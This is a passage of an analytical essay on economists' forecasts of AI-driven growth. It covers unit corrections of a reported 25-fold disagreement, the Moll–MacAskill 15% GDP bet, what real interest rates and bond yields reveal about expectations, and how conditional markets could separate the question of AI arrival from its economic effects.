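Their 4–5% forecast has no condition attached, so there is no condition whose probability we need to estimate. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly but don't specify how far, so we can't tell whether they would make the same forecast for AI that can do nearly all human work.

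### Correcting the 25-fold ratio

The AI Frontiers commentary that found a "25-fold" difference between Acemoglu and Korinek skipped the conversion to yearly rates. Correcting that makes the ratio ten times as large, and matching the other units then brings it down somewhat:

| Korinek and Suh | Acemoglu | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18% a year | 0.71% over ten years | 25 |
| 18% a year | 0.071% a year | 250 |
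| 16 extra points a year | 0.071 extra points a year | 225 |
| 16 extra points of GDP growth a year | 0.10 to 0.15 extra points of GDP growth a year | 110 to 160 |

The conditions still differ in the last row, so even that ratio doesn't measure how much the two economists disagree. Harford (2025) avoids both problems in a short newspaper column, *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* He gives Acemoglu's estimate as about 0.1 percentage points a year and notes that Epoch AI expects growth above 20% only "once certain preconditions are met".

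The same commentary has a chart of US GDP from 2026 to 2035 under nine published estimates. According to the note beneath it, AI Frontiers applied each source's growth rate to US GDP, and added a baseline of 2% where the source gave only extra growth. This makes the units match but puts estimates for different periods into the same decade, including Korinek and Suh's 18%, which their model reaches only after 20 years. AI Frontiers acknowledges in the note that some estimates aren't for US GDP, but doesn't mention the estimates' conditions.

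The headline gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars "by 2035" is also easy to misread. AI Frontiers doesn't show the calculation, but the figure roughly matches the difference in output added up over all ten years. An economy that produced $31 trillion in 2026 and then grew by 30% a year would produce about $1,320 trillion in total by the end of 2035. At 2.07% a year, it would produce about $340 trillion. The gap is $980 trillion over the decade, but only about $290 trillion in 2035 itself. (The commentary says the gap exceeds ten years of current world output. It is actually somewhat less, since the world produces well over $100 trillion a year.)

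Most of the ten-year gap that the commentary uses to measure the experts' disagreement comes from GATE, a simulation that its makers don't present as a forecast. Without GATE, the highest growth rate would be Korinek and Suh's 18%, and the gap would shrink by about 60%, to $390 trillion.

### The same questions for both sides

Converting units can't make the conditions match. For that, the authors would have to answer the same questions, for example:

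1. What is the chance that by the end of 2030 AI will be able to do nearly all human work, at no more than the cost of a human worker?
2. If it can, what is your mean forecast for US GDP growth per year from 2031 to 2040?
3. If it can't, what is your mean forecast?
4. What is your mean forecast overall?

The fourth answer should equal the average of the second and third, weighted by the first, so respondents can check their answers for mistakes. Also asking how much work firms would give to such AI would help separate disagreement about diffusion from disagreement about what AI does once firms use it.

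Five claims and four questions make twenty possible answers, but the published claims provide only two, both rough answers to the fourth question. Acemoglu's estimate implies total growth of about 2.1% a year, and Moll and Imas suggest 4–5%. This two-to-three-point difference appears to be a real disagreement between economists about what will happen, although one figure is an upper limit and the other a "reasonable baseline". It is far smaller than the gap between Acemoglu and GATE.

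Even ordinary forecasts can be conditional. The economist Gad Levanon expects US growth of 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Someone who expects 2.5% overall might agree with him about growth without a recession but think a recession is likely.

### What the 15% bet tests

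Moll's bet with MacAskill gives both sides a reason to answer carefully. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest quarterly level from a year or more earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous peak, a rebound from a recession wouldn't count.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis supplies the data. The bet settles as soon as the bureau publishes data for a qualifying quarter, or in early 2034 if there is none. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. The payments rise with consumer prices.

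Three other people joined on the same four-to-one terms. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on fast growth against Andrew Ho, who would owe them $200,000 in total. EconoTimes, reporting the economist Arnold Kling's account in November, gives the same odds but different stakes for Moll, who would pay $80,000 or receive $20,000. It also names the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Robin Hanson as participants. Neither appears in the August document, so the bet may have grown since then.

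The bet tests an unconditional claim. MacAskill's side wins only if very capable AI arrives, firms use it and output surges, all by 2033. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll. But the result may not show what the disagreement was about, because someone who doubts that such AI will arrive and someone who doubts that it would cause a surge should both bet on Moll's side.

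A win for Moll would also be fairly weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives the surge a 5% chance and another gives it 25%. If it doesn't happen, an observer who had trusted them equally should favor the first by only 0.95 to 0.75, or about 1.3 to 1, whereas if it does happen, the observer should favor the second by 5 to 1. Moll would win at any growth rate below 15%, so the bet can't distinguish Acemoglu's 2% from Moll and Imas's 4–5%.

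We also can't infer exactly what the bettors believe from the odds. Money is probably worth less to people in an economy that has just grown by 15%, and adjusting for inflation doesn't correct for that. Someone betting on fast growth for the money should therefore take the bet only if they think the probability is somewhat above 20%. MacAskill's winnings would go to charity, which makes his threshold harder to work out.

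An older bet handles this differently. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a wager that Matthew Barnett wins if world output exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by January 2043. The stakes are shares in a US stock index fund, worth $4,000 against $1,000 in July 2023, so they would grow with the stock market. But Barnett also wins if world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous peak, so a rush to power data centers could in principle win him the bet without explosive growth in output.

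### What real interest rates test

Investors bet on growth whenever they buy long-term government bonds. A bond's real interest rate is the return it pays above inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that this rate should rise a great deal if investors expect explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. In the simplest version, which economists call the Ramsey rule:

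*r* = *ρ* + *g* / *σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. *ρ* measures how strongly people prefer to have things sooner, and *σ* measures how willing they are to shift spending from one year to another. Chow and colleagues use 1% for *ρ* and 1 for *σ*. With these values, 1% growth implies a real interest rate of 2%, and 30% growth implies a rate of 31%.

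Those figures assume that investors are certain about growth. Chow and colleagues also give a more general equation that allows for uncertainty. Suppose investors think growth will be either 30% a year for the next 30 years or 2% a year. With the same values for *ρ* and *σ*, the general equation implies these rates on a 30-year bond:

| Probability of 30% growth | Mean growth | 30-year real interest rate |
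| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 16.0% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 27.2% | 11.2% |
| 100% | 30.0% | 31.3% |

The interest rate barely responds to a small chance of explosive growth because a bond pays a fixed amount. After 30 years of 30% growth, people would be about 2,600 times as rich, and the payment would mean almost nothing to them. Investors value the bond almost entirely for what it pays if there is no boom. A 10% chance of a boom makes a 30-year bond worth about 10% less, which raises its annual rate by less than 0.4 percentage points.

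The interest rate also combines the probability of a boom with its size. A rate of 5.4% could mean that investors see an even chance of 30% growth, or that they are certain of about 4.4% growth.

*AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was about 3% in August 2026, near its highest in 18 years. That is strong evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth soon. But by the table's arithmetic, we can't use the yield to distinguish a 10% chance of explosive growth from no chance, because a half-point error in *ρ*, which nobody observes directly, would hide the difference.

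Halperin takes a similar view in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He said in March that interest rates were "really ruling out" the extreme scenario over a short horizon, but that 5% growth would be hard to detect from them. The test is therefore evidence against the claim that markets expect 30% growth, but it is of little use for judging Moll and Imas's figure of 4–5%.

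Interest rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to expected growth. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) finds that the rise in ten-year yields between February and September 2026 was mostly in real rates. Investors who spoke to Robertson attributed the wider rise largely to borrowing. Large technology companies had already issued almost $220 billion of bonds that year, double the total for 2025, and governments were also borrowing heavily. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) blames government deficits, pointing out that long-term yields hardly moved when AI stocks fell in early November.

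Faster growth might not even raise interest rates. The economist Caleb Maresca has reached opposite conclusions with two models. In Maresca (2025), expectations of transformative AI raise interest rates well before any breakthrough. In a newer model, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the rate on safe assets falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. This can happen if the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to have less.

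Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how bond yields moved around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Interpreted through a simple model, the falls imply that the average release lowered investors' expectations of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made them think extreme outcomes were less likely. But Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations, including Maresca's, under which yields could have fallen even if investors expected faster growth.

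Growth forecasts based on company investment differ greatly from those based on bonds. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how much AI would have to raise productivity to justify the $755 billion that five technology companies planned to invest in 2026. With further assumptions about later breakthroughs, their model gives expected long-term growth of about 7% a year. Yet the interest rate on safe assets rises by only about half a percentage point, because the outcome is so uncertain that people want safe savings.

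If that model is right, investors could expect growth of 7% with little effect on the bond market. But the 7% figure depends on the companies having judged their investments correctly, and it is too high if they are overspending.

### What a conditional market adds

Bets and interest rates both combine the chance that advanced AI arrives with its effect on growth. A conditional market can separate them. Suppose a contract pays $1 if US GDP per person rises by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2038. The market cancels every trade and returns the money unless AI can do nearly all human work by the end of 2033. A trader who thinks such AI would have a 60% chance of causing that growth should buy at any price below 60 cents, even if she doubts that the AI will arrive. Skeptics of AI progress and modelers of explosive growth could then bet only on how such AI would affect growth.

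A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition doesn't occur. Suppose Lena thinks there is a 60% chance of a growth surge if a specified kind of AI arrives by the end of 2033. Marco thinks the chance is 5%, and he sells Lena a contract on the surge for 30 cents. If the AI hasn't arrived by the deadline, Lena gets her 30 cents back and neither of them makes or loses money. Traders who give the AI a 10% chance of arriving can therefore expect to profit from careful research only one time in ten.

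An ordinary forecast of the whole sequence, that the AI arrives and growth surges, always receives a score, but that score can favor one forecaster without testing the disagreement. Suppose Lena and Marco both give the AI a 30% chance of arriving. Lena's forecast for the sequence is then 18% and Marco's is 1.5%. If the AI doesn't arrive, Marco will have the lower squared error (0.0002 versus 0.032), even though they disagreed only about whether growth would surge if it did arrive.

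If people forecast growth under every scenario, as Karger and colleagues' respondents did, we can score at least one forecast from each person. If AI progress turns out to be moderate, for example, we can check what everyone expected under moderate progress. We still couldn't score the forecasts for rapid progress, which matter most in the dispute over explosive growth.

A conditional question also needs precise terms. *Within how many years after AGI has been achieved*, an online forecasting question, asks when US GDP will double after AGI. Its trigger is a widely recognized declaration that an AI system has achieved AGI or passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. An AI could pass this test without being able to do most jobs. The question also doesn't adjust GDP for inflation, so with real growth of 2% and inflation of 5%, GDP would double in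 about ten years without help from AI.

Forecasters can test conditional forecasts sooner by choosing conditions that will probably be met within a few years, such as AI completing most five-day software jobs. They could then predict what would follow, using measures that AI Frontiers recommends tracking, such as AI adoption in regulated industries, wage changes across occupations and patents per research dollar. Errors would show who misjudges how AI of a known ability affects the economy.

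GDP will be harder to interpret in those years. EconoTimes cites an estimate that AI investment contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the four quarters to September 2026. That is about ten times Acemoglu's estimate for GDP, but the two are compatible because this one measures spending on building AI, while his measures gains from using it.
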